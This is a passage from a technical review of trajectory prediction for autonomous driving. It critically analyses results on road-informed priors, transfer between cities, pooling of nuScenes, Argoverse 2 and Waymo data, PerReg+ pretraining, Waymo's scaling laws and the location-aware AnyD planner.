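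Liu and colleagues' tests on image classification suggest that both parts are necessary. On deliberately corrupted pictures, the plain network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.153 on average. Adding only spectral normalization raised this gap to 0.178, and adding only the Gaussian process raised it to 0.175, but adding both lowered it to 0.090. Ten separately trained networks did about as well, at 0.087, but took six times as long to run.

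The method covers only part of epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) points out that it leaves out uncertainty about the network's parameters. A different set of weights might fit the same traffic equally well but predict differently in a new city. Training several networks separately could reveal such differences, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that this method does not capture them.

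### How the road prior enters the training

As in the variational version, the network first learns to label each candidate as on-road or off-road. For the last layer, this training produces a best value θ₀ and a precision matrix P₀ for each candidate. Together they define a normal distribution, which is the prior for the traffic task.

By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the new posterior is, up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the traffic data plus the logarithm of the prior. The logarithm of a normal distribution is −½(θ − θ₀)ᵀP₀(θ − θ₀), again up to a constant. Training minimises a loss, so both terms change sign:

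L(θ) = −log p(y | x, θ) + (λ/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀP₀(θ − θ₀).

Schlauch and colleagues print a minus sign before the penalty, which must be a mistake. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from θ₀, and the first term grows only about linearly. With a minus, the loss would therefore fall without limit as the weights moved away from θ₀, and training could not have produced the results they report. The corresponding formula in Liu and colleagues' paper, where θ₀ is zero and P₀ is the identity matrix, has a plus.

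The penalty resembles the one in the variational version, but P₀ also records how weights depend on each other. Suppose the road labels determine only the sum of two weights. The penalty is then large for raising both weights, but very small for raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. The variational version treats every weight separately, so it cannot make this distinction.

A full precision matrix for the more than 30 million weights in the rest of the network would be impractical, so Schlauch and colleagues use the identity matrix instead. The penalty then pulls each of these weights equally towards its value from the road task, whether or not that task depended on it. They argue that this is sufficient because features that help with the road should also help with traffic.

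They set λ to the inverse of the effective dataset size. If the first term is an average over samples, as is usual, this weight follows from Bayes' rule. The penalty would then have 100 times as much weight with 1% of the data as with all of it.

### Training on 1% of nuScenes

Schlauch and colleagues tested four models at every data size: plain CoverNet, CoverNet pretrained on the road labels, the Gaussian-process model without the road prior, and the informed model, which has both. Each receives one second of history and predicts six seconds ahead. At 100%, 10% and 3% of nuScenes, they also tested the variational model, run once with the mean of each weight, and its errors were larger than the informed model's each time. The table gives minADE_1 in metres for the other four, with NLL in brackets, averaged over five runs.

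| Share of data | Samples | Plain | Pretrained | Gaussian process | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32,186 | 4.92 (3.47) | 4.60 (3.21) | 4.53 (3.23) | 4.45 (3.19) |
| 30% | 9,656 | 5.40 (3.68) | 5.08 (3.47) | 4.68 (3.37) | 4.58 (3.31) |
| 10% | 3,219 | 5.89 (3.99) | 6.09 (3.89) | 5.00 (3.60) | 4.96 (3.52) |
| 5% | 1,609 | 5.90 (4.26) | 6.62 (4.30) | 5.07 (3.90) | 5.01 (3.72) |
| 3% | 966 | 6.23 (4.53) | 7.52 (4.61) | 5.56 (4.61) | 5.44 (3.90) |
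| 1% | 322 | 8.39 (5.23) | 8.44 (5.52) | 6.33 (5.48) | 5.39 (4.40) |

Cutting the data to 1% raises the plain model's error by 3.47 metres and the informed model's by 0.94. At 1%, the informed model's error is 3.00 metres lower than the plain model's. The Gaussian process with spectral normalization accounts for 2.06 metres of this difference and the road prior for the other 0.94. Schlauch and colleagues did not test the Gaussian process and spectral normalization separately on traffic, so it is unclear which contributes more to the 2.06 metres.

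Almost all of the prior's effect on distance error appears in the last row, where the models train on 1% of the data. With 3% to 100% of the data, the prior lowers the error by 0.04 to 0.12 metres, which is about as much as the error varies between runs. The 1% subset has only 322 samples, less than one recorded path for each of the 415 candidates, so it makes sense that prior knowledge matters more there. But the jump may also be partly due to chance. Schlauch and colleagues drew each subset once and used it for every model and run, so the five runs don't show how results would vary with a different 322 samples. The informed model is even slightly more accurate at 1% than at 3%, which suggests that the choice of samples matters.

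NLL is more informative here. A uniform guess over 415 candidates has an NLL of ln 415, or 6.03, and the informed model reaches 3.19 with all the data. With 1% of the data, the Gaussian-process model scores 5.48, only a fifth of the way from guessing to 3.19, while the informed model scores 4.40, more than half of the way. At 1%, the correct candidate typically gets a probability of 0.42% from the Gaussian-process model and 1.2% from the informed one, compared with 0.24% from a uniform guess.

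The Gaussian process and the prior help in different ways. With 3% and 1% of the data, the Gaussian process alone gives a much better most-likely path than the plain model but a slightly worse NLL. Spreading probability widely is reasonable for a model that has seen only 322 examples, but the resulting predictions are not very informative. Adding the prior improves the NLL at every data size, by 0.04 with all the data and by 1.08 with 1%.

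With 1% of the training data, no model's most probable path is accurate. The constant-velocity rule, with an error of 4.61 metres, is more accurate than the informed model's most probable path when that model trains on 10% of the data or less. But at 1%, the best of the informed model's five most probable paths is off by 2.68 metres on average, compared with 3.44 metres for the plain model.

Errors hardly rise when the training data are halved. Schlauch and colleagues attribute this to the many repetitive scenes, such as driving along a straight road, which a model can learn from half the data. They add that an average over the whole test set can hide growing errors in rare situations until the data become very scarce.

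### What the prior seems to contribute

Keeping predictions on the road does not seem to be the only way the prior helps. At 1% of nuScenes, the prior raises drivable-area compliance from 70% to 79%, but the plain model already reaches 81%. At 3%, the prior lowers the NLL from 4.61 to 3.90 while compliance stays at 86%. Compliance counts paths and ignores their probabilities, so the prior may still have shifted some probability onto the road.

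Extra training in reading traffic pictures may again account for part of the gain. The 2024 paper describes only the observed traffic as reduced, which suggests that the road labels still came from all the scenes, as in Schlauch and colleagues' 2022 experiments. In that case, the informed model in the 1% test was trained on about 32,000 pictures, while the models without road labels were trained on 322. Training a control model on the same 32,000 pictures with an unrelated label would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training.

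### The same test on Argoverse 2

Argoverse 2 has five times as many training samples, with 161,379 left after Schlauch and colleagues removed pedestrians and cyclists. Each model assigns probabilities to 518 candidate paths. With all the data, the four models perform almost equally, with errors between 3.51 and 3.60 metres. With 1% of the data, the error is 5.96 metres for the plain model, 6.52 for the pretrained model, 5.02 for the Gaussian-process model and 5.00 for the informed model. The informed model's prior barely changes the top path's error, but it lowers the NLL from 3.96 to 3.75, which corresponds to about 23% more probability on the correct path.

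The result on 1% of Argoverse 2 is similar to the one on 5% of nuScenes, which has almost exactly as many samples (1,614 in Argoverse 2). It looks much weaker than the nuScenes result only if the difference in dataset size is ignored.

| Training set | Error without prior | Error with prior | NLL without prior | NLL with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of nuScenes (1,609) | 5.07 | 5.01 | 3.90 | 3.72 |
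| 1% of Argoverse 2 (1,614) | 5.02 | 5.00 | 3.96 | 3.75 |

The number of samples matters more here than the percentage of the data. With around 1,600 samples, the road prior improves the predicted probabilities but barely changes the most likely path. The 0.94-metre gain comes from a single subset of 322 samples, and no Argoverse 2 test used so few.

### Why pretraining backfires

Pretraining makes the top path worse when the model is trained on 10% of nuScenes or less. Schlauch and colleagues suspect that the starting weights are too strongly biased towards drivability.

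The other scores support this. Road labels reward the model for scoring every on-road candidate highly, whether it stops at once or continues at full speed along the same lane. Two such candidates can end tens of metres apart after six seconds, and the map gives no basis for choosing between them. A model that stays close to its pretrained weights would therefore rank the correct path high but make a poor top choice. At 3% of nuScenes, the pretrained model ranks the correct candidate 37th on average, compared with 59th for the plain model, but the pretrained model's distance error is 1.29 metres higher. Schlauch and colleagues write that pretraining can be substantially worse on every score except compliance when data are scarce, but the rank results contradict this at every data size.

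The pretrained model's error also varies less between runs. With 1% of the data, its standard deviation is 0.07 metres, against 1.16 for the plain model, as one would expect if all the runs stayed near the same starting point. Tuning may have contributed, because a lower learning rate keeps a network closer to where it started. Schlauch and colleagues chose each model's settings on the full dataset, and in the 2022 experiments this gave the pretrained model a quarter of the plain model's learning rate.

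The reason the informed model avoids the problem is less clear, since its penalty pulls it towards weights learned from the same labels. One likely reason is that P₀ lets the last layer's weights change where the road labels did not determine them. Another is that the Gaussian process helps when data is scarce, even without the prior. No model in the comparison used a Gaussian process and pretraining without the penalty, so the experiments cannot separate these explanations.

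### Between Boston and Singapore

To test transfer between cities, Schlauch and colleagues trained each model on the nuScenes data from one city and tested it in both cities. The table shows the two measures of transfer loss, calculated from minADE_1. The last column compares each model with one of the same design trained in the target city.

| Move | Model | Error in source city | Error in target city | Rise over source city | Excess over target-trained model |
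|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | Plain | 5.02 | 5.69 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| | Pretrained | 4.78 | 5.63 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| | Gaussian process | 4.62 | 4.94 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| | Informed | 4.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Singapore to Boston | Plain | 5.33 | 5.83 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| | Pretrained | 5.47 | 6.65 | 1.18 | 1.87 |
| | Gaussian process | 4.48 | 5.38 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| | Informed | 4.43 | 5.36 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

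When the Boston-trained models are tested in Singapore, the informed model looks twice as robust as the plain one if each is compared with its own error in Boston. But the plain model is only 7% worse than its Singapore-trained counterpart, while the informed model is 9% worse than its own. The plain model's gap is smaller because its Singapore-trained counterpart is so poor. The informed model is still the better choice for Singapore, where its error is 0.87 metres lower than the plain model's.

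The two measures agree when averaged over both directions, because each then subtracts the same two errors, from models tested in their own city, from the same two errors of models tested in the other city. The average transfer loss is 0.59 metres for the plain model, 0.61 for the Gaussian-process model and 0.63 for the informed one. Pretraining raises it to 1.02. So neither the Gaussian process nor the prior makes the top path less sensitive to the change of city, though both make the model better in its own city and in the new one.

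The prior itself contributes little. On the move to Singapore it lowers the error by 0.12 metres, the same as in Boston. From Singapore to Boston it lowers the error by 0.02 metres, leaves the NLL at 3.65 and slightly worsens the average rank of the correct candidate, from 20.8 to 21.6. Schlauch and colleagues say that the informed model consistently improves generalisation across locations. This is true of its distance errors compared with the plain model's, but most of the improvement comes from the Gaussian process.

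The Singapore-trained Gaussian-process model keeps 85% of its predicted paths on the road in Singapore and 90% in Boston, yet its error is 0.90 metres higher in Boston. It mostly stays on the road there but predicts the wrong path, or perhaps the wrong speed. This suggests that road knowledge helps so little because the map doesn't show how Boston drivers behave.

When tested in the city where it did not train, the informed model has an error of 5.13 metres, weighted by the number of test samples in each city. This is higher than the constant-velocity rule's 4.61 metres over the same samples. When the informed model trains in the city where it is tested, its error is 4.47 metres. Its best-of-five errors in the city where it did not train are much lower, at 2.60 and 2.68 metres, but the plain model's are similar, at 2.73 and 2.64 metres.

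The Gaussian process was designed to become less certain in an unfamiliar city, but the scores do not show whether it did. NLL rises by 0.26 for both Gaussian-process models from Boston to Singapore, but NLL depends on both the error and the width of the predictions.

### Unequal samples and the source of the maps

Singapore has 36% fewer training samples than Boston, which makes the performance drop look too small for a model trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, and too large for the reverse.

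The data-reduction results indicate roughly how large this bias is. Halving the nuScenes data raises the error of the two Gaussian-process models by only 0.03 to 0.04 metres, so the smaller sample should hardly affect their transfer losses of 0.39 to 0.86 metres. The plain model's apparently small loss of 0.36 metres in Singapore is the least reliable figure in the comparison. Halving the data adds 0.23 metres to its error, a large part of that loss, and its Singapore-trained runs vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.40 metres.

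Sample size also does not explain why pretraining failed in the move from Singapore to Boston. In the data-reduction tests, pretraining still helped with 9,656 nuScenes samples drawn from both cities, but with 12,557 samples from Singapore alone, it raised the error in Boston by 0.82 metres.

Schlauch and colleagues do not state which cities' maps trained the prior in these tests. They write that the road task and the traffic task differ only in their labels and losses, which suggests that a Boston model learned the road from Boston scenes. But in the 2022 data-reduction tests they took road labels from all available scenes, which would suggest that the prior was trained on both cities. The pretrained model's compliance in Singapore is 93% after training in Boston and 94% after training in Singapore, a difference too small to settle the question.

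If the maps came from both cities, the informed model had already been trained on maps of the target city, so the test was not strictly zero-shot transfer. If they came only from the source city, the small effect of the prior is less surprising, and training the prior on the target city's map might help but remains untested.

### A later version with more traffic rules

In 2024 Schlauch and colleagues planned to move the method to transformers, which many newer predictors use, but their next paper still uses CoverNet and ResNet-50. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) presents a model named SHIFT, which adds a noise term and a set of traffic rules. The noise term varies with the scene, because a car's path is harder to predict at a junction than on an open road. The rules cover red lights,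 right of way and pedestrian crossings. A language model translates each rule into a short program that checks every candidate path against the map, and a person reviews the program.

SHIFT's error is 4.15 metres when trained on all of nuScenes, compared with 4.45 for the 2024 informed model. With 10% of the data, the errors are 4.60 and 4.96 metres. Manas and colleagues did not test SHIFT with 1% of the data. SHIFT's error is 4.48 metres on the transfer from Boston to Singapore and 4.97 in the other direction. The transfer loss averaged over both directions is 0.45 metres, lower than the roughly 0.6 of the earlier models.

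It is hard to tell what the rules contributed to that reduction, because the baseline labelled as having no rules in the city comparison matches the 2024 model with the road prior on every distance error and all but one standard deviation. The 2024 model without the prior had errors of 4.94 and 5.38 metres on the two moves between cities, while the newer table lists 4.82 and 5.36 for the no-rules baseline.

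In a separate test with all the data, Manas and colleagues removed rules from SHIFT. Without any rules, its error is 4.22 metres and its NLL is 3.19. The drivable-area rule alone gives 4.25 and 3.20, so it doesn't help at this data size. The stopping rules alone give 4.10 and 3.17. They concern when a driver will stop, which can't be predicted from the shape of the road. Manas and colleagues did not repeat this test with little data or across cities, where the drivable-area rule might be more useful.

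Schlauch and Klein say they also applied informative priors to MultiPath, another predictor that chooses among candidate paths, but give no separate figures for it. Manas and colleagues say that extending the method to models that generate paths freely is an open problem.

### From Palo Alto and Miami to other American cities

Schlauch and colleagues repeated the 2024 city test on Argoverse 2, where traffic drives on the right in every city. They trained on either Palo Alto or Miami, then tested in that city and in the other five cities combined.

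| Trained in | Model | Error in source city | Error in the other five | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto (9,968 samples) | Plain | 4.94 | 5.02 | 0.08 |
| | Pretrained | 4.91 | 5.33 | 0.42 |
| | Gaussian process | 4.23 | 4.55 | 0.32 |
| | Informed | 4.23 | 4.57 | 0.34 |
| Miami (42,214 samples) | Plain | 4.02 | 4.29 | 0.27 |
| | Pretrained | 3.91 | 4.31 | 0.40 |
| | Gaussian process | 3.88 | 4.15 | 0.27 |
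| | Informed | 3.88 | 4.17 | 0.29 |

The prior does not improve the top path in any of these tests. It lowers the NLL in the other cities from 3.37 to 3.35 after training in Palo Alto and from 3.11 to 3.09 after training in Miami. The Gaussian process helps a good deal when the model is trained in Palo Alto and much less when it is trained in Miami, which has four times as many samples. This fits the data-reduction results, in which its advantage on Argoverse 2 shrank as the data grew. The plain model's error rises by only 0.08 metres from Palo Alto to the other cities, but this means little because its error in those cities has a standard deviation of 0.42 metres.

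The other measure of transfer loss needs a model trained on the five target cities, which Schlauch and colleagues did not report. Their data-reduction tests offer a rough substitute, because those subsets mix all six cities. When the informed model is trained on 30% of Argoverse 2, or about 48,400 samples, its error across the six cities is 3.96 metres. When it is trained on 42,214 samples from Miami, its error in the other five is 4.17 metres. Training on about 8,100 samples from all six cities gives an error of 4.41 metres, compared with 4.57 metres in the other five cities after training on a larger set of 9,968 samples from Palo Alto. These gaps of 0.21 and 0.16 metres are approximate because the test sets differ slightly, but both are larger than any reduction in top-path error that the road prior produced in the city tests.

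## Pooling datasets from many cities

Combining datasets from several companies gives a predictor more traffic and more cities to learn from than any single dataset does. Feng and colleagues built UniTraj in 2024 to combine datasets in this way. They used it to measure how poorly predictors trained on one dataset perform on another, and how much they improve when trained on all the datasets together.

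UniTraj includes nuScenes, Argoverse 2, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. Feng and colleagues report that it covers 15 cities, 1,337 hours and more than 2 million samples. The pooled training set excludes nuPlan, which has no official split for prediction and is used only to compare cities. The 1,337 hours apparently exclude nuPlan too, since it has 1,282 hours on its own. Waymo supplies most of the pooled samples, with 1.8 million, compared with 180,000 from Argoverse 2 and 32,000 (1.6%) from nuScenes.

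### One format for every dataset

A network trained on data in one format can fail on data in another because of the format alone, so UniTraj converts every sample to a common format. It moves the origin to the vehicle whose path the model must predict and turns the axes to match that vehicle's heading, which removes each city's own map coordinates. It cuts every recording to eight seconds, here two of history and six of future. It keeps two-dimensional position, velocity and heading, which every dataset has, and adds acceleration. It drops Waymo's vehicle sizes because nuScenes lacks them. It also redraws the map within 100 metres, with a point every half metre and one set of labels for lanes, crossings and speed bumps.

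The common format gives a model only two of the five seconds of history that Argoverse 2 offers, so the model's errors are not comparable with those on Argoverse 2's own leaderboard. The format also does not change which vehicles each company picked as samples.

A different dataset does not always mean a different city. Detroit appears in both Argoverse 2 and the Waymo data, and nuScenes and nuPlan share Boston and Singapore. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which reuses UniTraj's format, takes only the Pittsburgh scenes from nuPlan's training data to avoid training and testing on the same maps.

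### From one dataset to another

Feng and colleagues trained three transformer-based predictors: MTR (60.1 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and AutoBot (1.5 million). Each model predicts six possible paths. The table gives brier-minFDE, which is the distance between the best path's endpoint and the actual endpoint, plus a penalty for giving that path a low probability. Each cell lists the scores for MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot in that order.

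| Trained on | Samples | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 / 3.06 / 3.36 | 4.50 / 4.68 / 4.48 | 7.38 / 7.16 / 6.89 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 / 3.69 / 4.35 | 2.08 / 2.38 / 2.51 | 4.68 / 4.80 / 4.43 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 / 3.12 / 3.73 | 3.63 / 3.60 / 3.23 | 2.13 / 2.10 / 2.47 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 / 2.32 / 3.07 | 1.99 / 2.12 / 2.54 | 2.13 / 2.09 / 2.47 |

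Each model does better on a dataset's test set when trained on that dataset than when trained on either of the other two. How much better depends heavily on which two datasets are involved and which one is used for testing. On Waymo, MTR trained on nuScenes has an error of 7.38, three and a half times that of MTR trained on Waymo. On nuScenes, the Waymo-trained model's error is only 0.24 higher than that of the nuScenes-trained one.

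The transfer loss of 0.24 makes the transfer look better than it is, because the reference model was trained on so few nuScenes samples. MTR trained on all three datasets gets 2.27 on nuScenes, and compared with that result, the transfer loss is about 0.83.

The large models are more accurate on the dataset they were trained on, but not always on a new one. AutoBot, the smallest of the three models, has the lowest error in all four transfers to Argoverse 2 or Waymo, but the highest in the two transfers to nuScenes.

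Training on a different dataset hurts pedestrian prediction less than vehicle prediction. When AutoBot trains on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo, its error on Waymo is 79% higher for vehicles and 25% higher for pedestrians. When it trains on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2, its error on Argoverse 2 is 29% higher for vehicles and 14% higher for pedestrians. Road layout and traffic rules probably affect pedestrians less, though Feng and colleagues did not test this.

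### Changing only the city

To rule out differences in labelling, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 nuPlan samples from one city at a time. The scores are again brier-minFDE.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The average transfer loss is 1.45 relative to a model trained in the target city. AutoBot's average loss between datasets is 1.76 when each training set has 30,000 samples. The two experiments use different sample sizes and cities, but they suggest that much of the loss between datasets comes from differences between the places rather than from file formats or labels.

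Feng and colleagues attribute the Singapore model's poor average to left-hand traffic. This is plausible, but driving side cannot explain all of the losses between cities, because the Boston model loses more in Pittsburgh (1.7), where people also drive on the right, than in Singapore (1.3). The Pittsburgh model loses 0.5 in Boston. Something about Pittsburgh makes it hard for models trained elsewhere and makes its data useful for training, but the experiment does not show what. Other researchers have held more of these factors fixed by re-splitting a single dataset.

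### What pooling adds, and for whom

Training on all three datasets helps most where local data are scarcest. Compared with training on each dataset alone, it reduces MTR's error by 21% on nuScenes and 4% on Argoverse 2, and makes no difference on Waymo. At the time of submission, the MTR model trained on all three ranked first among public methods on the nuScenes leaderboard, with a minADE_5 of 0.96 metres against 1.02 for the runner-up.

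Most of the improvement on nuScenes comes from manoeuvres that are rare in its own training set. Pooling reduces MTR's error from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns and from 8.13 to 2.98 on right U-turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight paths. The error for stationary vehicles rises from 2.15 to 2.23, although Feng and colleagues write that the pooled model is better on every type.

They also sorted the samples by difficulty, measured as the distance between a vehicle's true final position and the one a Kalman filter predicts by extrapolating its past motion. Pooling cuts the error from 4.52 to 2.97 on samples of medium difficulty, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 on the hardest ones.

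Feng and colleagues attribute AutoBot's smaller gains to its size, since a network with 1.5 million parameters may lack the capacity to learn more from the extra data. But Wayformer has about a quarter as many parameters as MTR and still gains more on both nuScenes and Argoverse 2. The three networks also differ in design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of capacity.

The pooled results provide little evidence about how models perform in a new city, because the pool contains training data from every dataset in the test. The table has no results for a model trained on two datasets and tested on the third. The nuScenes results give some indication of how much local samples matter. MTR trained on Waymo alone has an error of 3.10 on nuScenes. Adding the other two datasets, about a tenth of the pool, lowers it to 2.27.

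Training on the datasets one after another is a poor substitute for pooling them. When AutoBot was trained on 30,000 Waymo samples and then fine-tuned on Argoverse 2, its error fell by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but rose by 0.52 on Waymo.

### Size or diversity?

In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on growing shares of the pool, from 20% to 100%, and its average error fell at every step. The improvement could come from the amount of data or its variety, since a larger share of the pool also contains more kinds of scene. They therefore repeated the transfer test with 30,000 random samples from each dataset.

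| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
| Waymo | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| All three | 3.25 | 2.80 | 3.13 |

Models trained on Waymo still do best on an unfamiliar dataset, followed by those trained on Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes, so the number of samples cannot be the only reason for the order. Feng and colleagues attribute it to the diversity of the data. Waymo has about twice as many turns as the others, and only 24% of its samples fall in the easiest range for the Kalman filter, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

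This is reasonable evidence that size alone doesn't explain the results, but weaker evidence that diversity does, because the datasets also differ in other ways, including label quality and the number of cities. Argoverse 2 is slightly easier than nuScenes by the Kalman measure, yet models trained on Argoverse 2 transfer better to Waymo. The same number of samples can also cover different numbers of situations. The nuScenes samples come from at most 850 scenes, so 30,000 of them include dozens from the same 20 seconds of driving, while 30,000 Waymo samples can come from almost as many separate scenes.

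The bottom row does not separate the effect of size from that of diversity either. Feng and colleagues attribute its lower errors to adding more data, which implies that this model was trained on 90,000 samples. A mixture of 10,000 samples from each dataset would have been a fairer test. An even better test would use a fixed number of samples from one city, then from two, then from six, all recorded by the same company.

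The two tables together show the effect of more data from the same source. Increasing the training set from 30,000 Waymo samples to 1.8 million lowers AutoBot's error by 0.75 on Waymo, 0.69 on nuScenes and 0.81 on Argoverse 2. Because these improvements are similar, the gap between the error on Waymo and the error on the other datasets barely changes, going from 1.20 to 1.26 for nuScenes and from 0.82 to 0.76 for Argoverse 2. One would expect this from the theoretical bound on transfer error.

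A large synthetic dataset can help very little if its scenes are too unlike real traffic. Feng and colleagues generated 30,000 scenarios in a simulator. AutoBot trained only on these had an error of 14.35 on nuScenes. When it was trained on them first and then on nuScenes, its error was 3.56, compared with 3.55 when trained on nuScenes alone.

### PerReg+: learning more from the same recordings

In *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting*, Messaoud, Cord and Alahi (2025) used UniTraj's format to build a predictor called PerReg+. All three had worked on UniTraj. PerReg+ gets an extra round of training on the recordings before it learns the prediction task.

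In this pretraining, the program hides 90% of the past time steps, 97% of the future ones and 75% of the map points, and the network must rebuild whole tracks and lane segments from the remaining fragments. A second copy of the network's encoder processes the full scene, including the future, and the first copy learns to produce the same summary from the fragments. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first's, so neither needs labels. The pretraining also teaches the network to predict several possible paths.

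Prompt tuning then adapts the pretrained network by training only the final prediction layer and short lists of added vectors, called prompts, while nearly all of the network's weights stay fixed. The network learned to sort scenes into groups during pretraining, and each group has its own list of prompts. The part of the network that produces the paths takes these prompts along with its other inputs.

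Messaoud and colleagues report that pretraining reduces brier-minFDE by 6.8% on smaller datasets and by 11.8% in cross-domain tests. The two figures have different references:

- The 6.8% matches the fall from 2.81 to 2.62 on nuScenes, where 2.81 is the error of a rival pretrained model, Forecast-MAE. Compared with its own version without pretraining, at 3.06, PerReg+ improves by 14%. On Argoverse 2, the other smaller dataset, it is slightly worse than the rival, at 2.07 against 2.05.
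- The 11.8% is the fall from 3.12 to 2.75 when the model trains on Waymo and takes its test on nuScenes. Here the reference is PerReg+ without pretraining.

That unpretrained version has exactly the same errors as UniTraj's Wayformer in all seven tests that the two papers share, so the 11.8% can be compared with the transfer table above. How much of the transfer loss pretraining recovers depends on how the loss is measured. With pretraining, the Waymo-trained model's error rises by 0.70 from Waymo to nuScenes, about a third less than the 1.02 without it. But pretraining helps the nuScenes-trained model even more, so the gap between the two models' errors on nuScenes grows slightly, from 0.06 to 0.13.

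Messaoud and colleagues credit prompt tuning for the better transfer, but their transfer tests do not isolate its effect, and in an ablation on nuScenes it lowered the error only from 2.64 to 2.62. When some local data are available, prompt tuning also helps less than fine-tuning the whole network. For a model first trained on Waymo, tuning the prompts on nuScenes brings the error to 2.53, while fine-tuning the whole network brings it to 2.27. PerReg+ reaches almost the same error, 2.28, when trained on all three datasets together, which suggests that Argoverse 2 contributes little to the pooled result on nuScenes.

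PerReg+ also puts numbers on the value of a larger pool.

| Share of the pool | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.43 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| 40% | 2.40 | 2.17 | 2.16 |
| 60% | 2.33 | 2.09 | 2.11 |
| 80% | 2.33 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 100% | 2.28 | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| All of the tested dataset, nothing else | 2.62 | 2.07 | 2.05 |

Training on a fifth of the pool, which includes only about 6,400 nuScenes samples, gives a lower error on nuScenes than training on all 32,000 nuScenes samples alone. On Argoverse 2, training on about 80% of the pool matches the error from training on all of Argoverse 2 alone. Adding the other two datasets to Waymo reduces the error on Waymo by almost nothing, and each further fifth of the pool lowers that error by less than the one before.

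### Waymo's scaling laws

Public datasets are too small to show where this curve leads. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of Waymo's own recordings, more than 300 times the public pool. They trained 84 transformers, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict eight road users jointly over 11 seconds. Their analysis starts from a formula that researchers also use for language models:

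L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the prediction loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training examples. More data reduce only the last term, and each doubling removes the same fraction of what is left of it. If β were 0.3, for instance, each doubling would remove about 19%. Neither more data nor a larger model can bring the loss below E.

The loss fell smoothly as training compute increased. The best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.63, and the best number of training examples as compute to the power 0.44. With ten times as much compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that, for the same compute, the best driving model is around 50 times smaller than the best language model, and is therefore trained on far more data relative to its size. They suspect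 this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of driving data to cover the rare cases.

The gains carried over to closed-loop tests. As the pretraining budget grew, the simulated car had fewer failed runs, in which it collided or progressed much faster or slower than the human driver. This partly addresses the concern that open-loop scores do not predict driving performance, at least for models of the same design at different scales.

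These results are good evidence for collecting more data in cities where a company already drives, but much weaker evidence about a new city, because Baniodeh and colleagues did not hold one out. They list the geographic mix of the data among the open questions. The loss also levelled off towards a constant, and they could not tell whether this was due to the true unpredictability of traffic or to their set-up, such as overlapping examples and a limited description of each scene.

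One of their smaller experiments may matter more for expansion to new cities. They trained models only on the other road users in Waymo's recordings, then had them predict what the Waymo car would do. Ten miles of this observed driving were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. A company could therefore learn something just by observing traffic in a new city. However, all the recordings came from Waymo cars, so the observed drivers were on the same roads at the same times as Waymo's own drivers.

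### A model that knows which city it is in

Where local customs differ, as with left turns in Pittsburgh, the same input can call for different actions in different cities, and a model trained on the pooled data can only learn an average. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, Conference on Robot Learning, 2023) proposed giving the model the car's location.

The AnyD planner uses conditional imitation learning, which is behaviour cloning with a navigation command such as "turn left" as an added input. It takes a front camera image, the car's speed, the command and the name of the city, and predicts five waypoints over the next 2.5 seconds. Each city has its own trainable list of 512 numbers. An attention module combines this list with the image features to calculate a weight for each of the 512 feature channels, so the same image can produce a different plan in another city.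 Two extra training losses push apart the plans for different commands and the channel weights for different cities.

Zhu and colleagues combined data from Argoverse 2, nuScenes and Waymo, covering 11 cities. The table shows the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path as they added each component.

| Planner | Error in metres |
|---|---|
| Earlier planner (BEV Planner) | 1.24 |
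| New planner without location | 1.16 |
| City label simply appended | 1.14 |
| City label with attention module | 1.09 |
| Full AnyD, with the extra losses | 1.05 |

The paper's headline improvement of over 14%, or 0.19 metres, is the difference between the first and last rows. A redesign of the planner unrelated to geography accounts for 0.08 metres of this, location with the attention module for 0.07, and the extra losses for 0.04. The closed-loop comparison, in the CARLA simulator, is also with the earlier planner. AnyD raises the driving score from 0.36 to 0.50 there, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to location.

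Even the 0.07 metres may not reflect local customs. Each of the 11 cities comes from only one of the three datasets, so the city's name also identifies which company's car and camera took the picture. The results by city add to this doubt. AnyD's gain over the same planner without location is 0.22 metres in Austin and 0.16 in Washington, but 0.07 in Singapore, the only city with left-hand traffic. In Singapore and in Pittsburgh, whose left turns the paper uses as an example, TCP, a planner that ignores location, does slightly better than AnyD.

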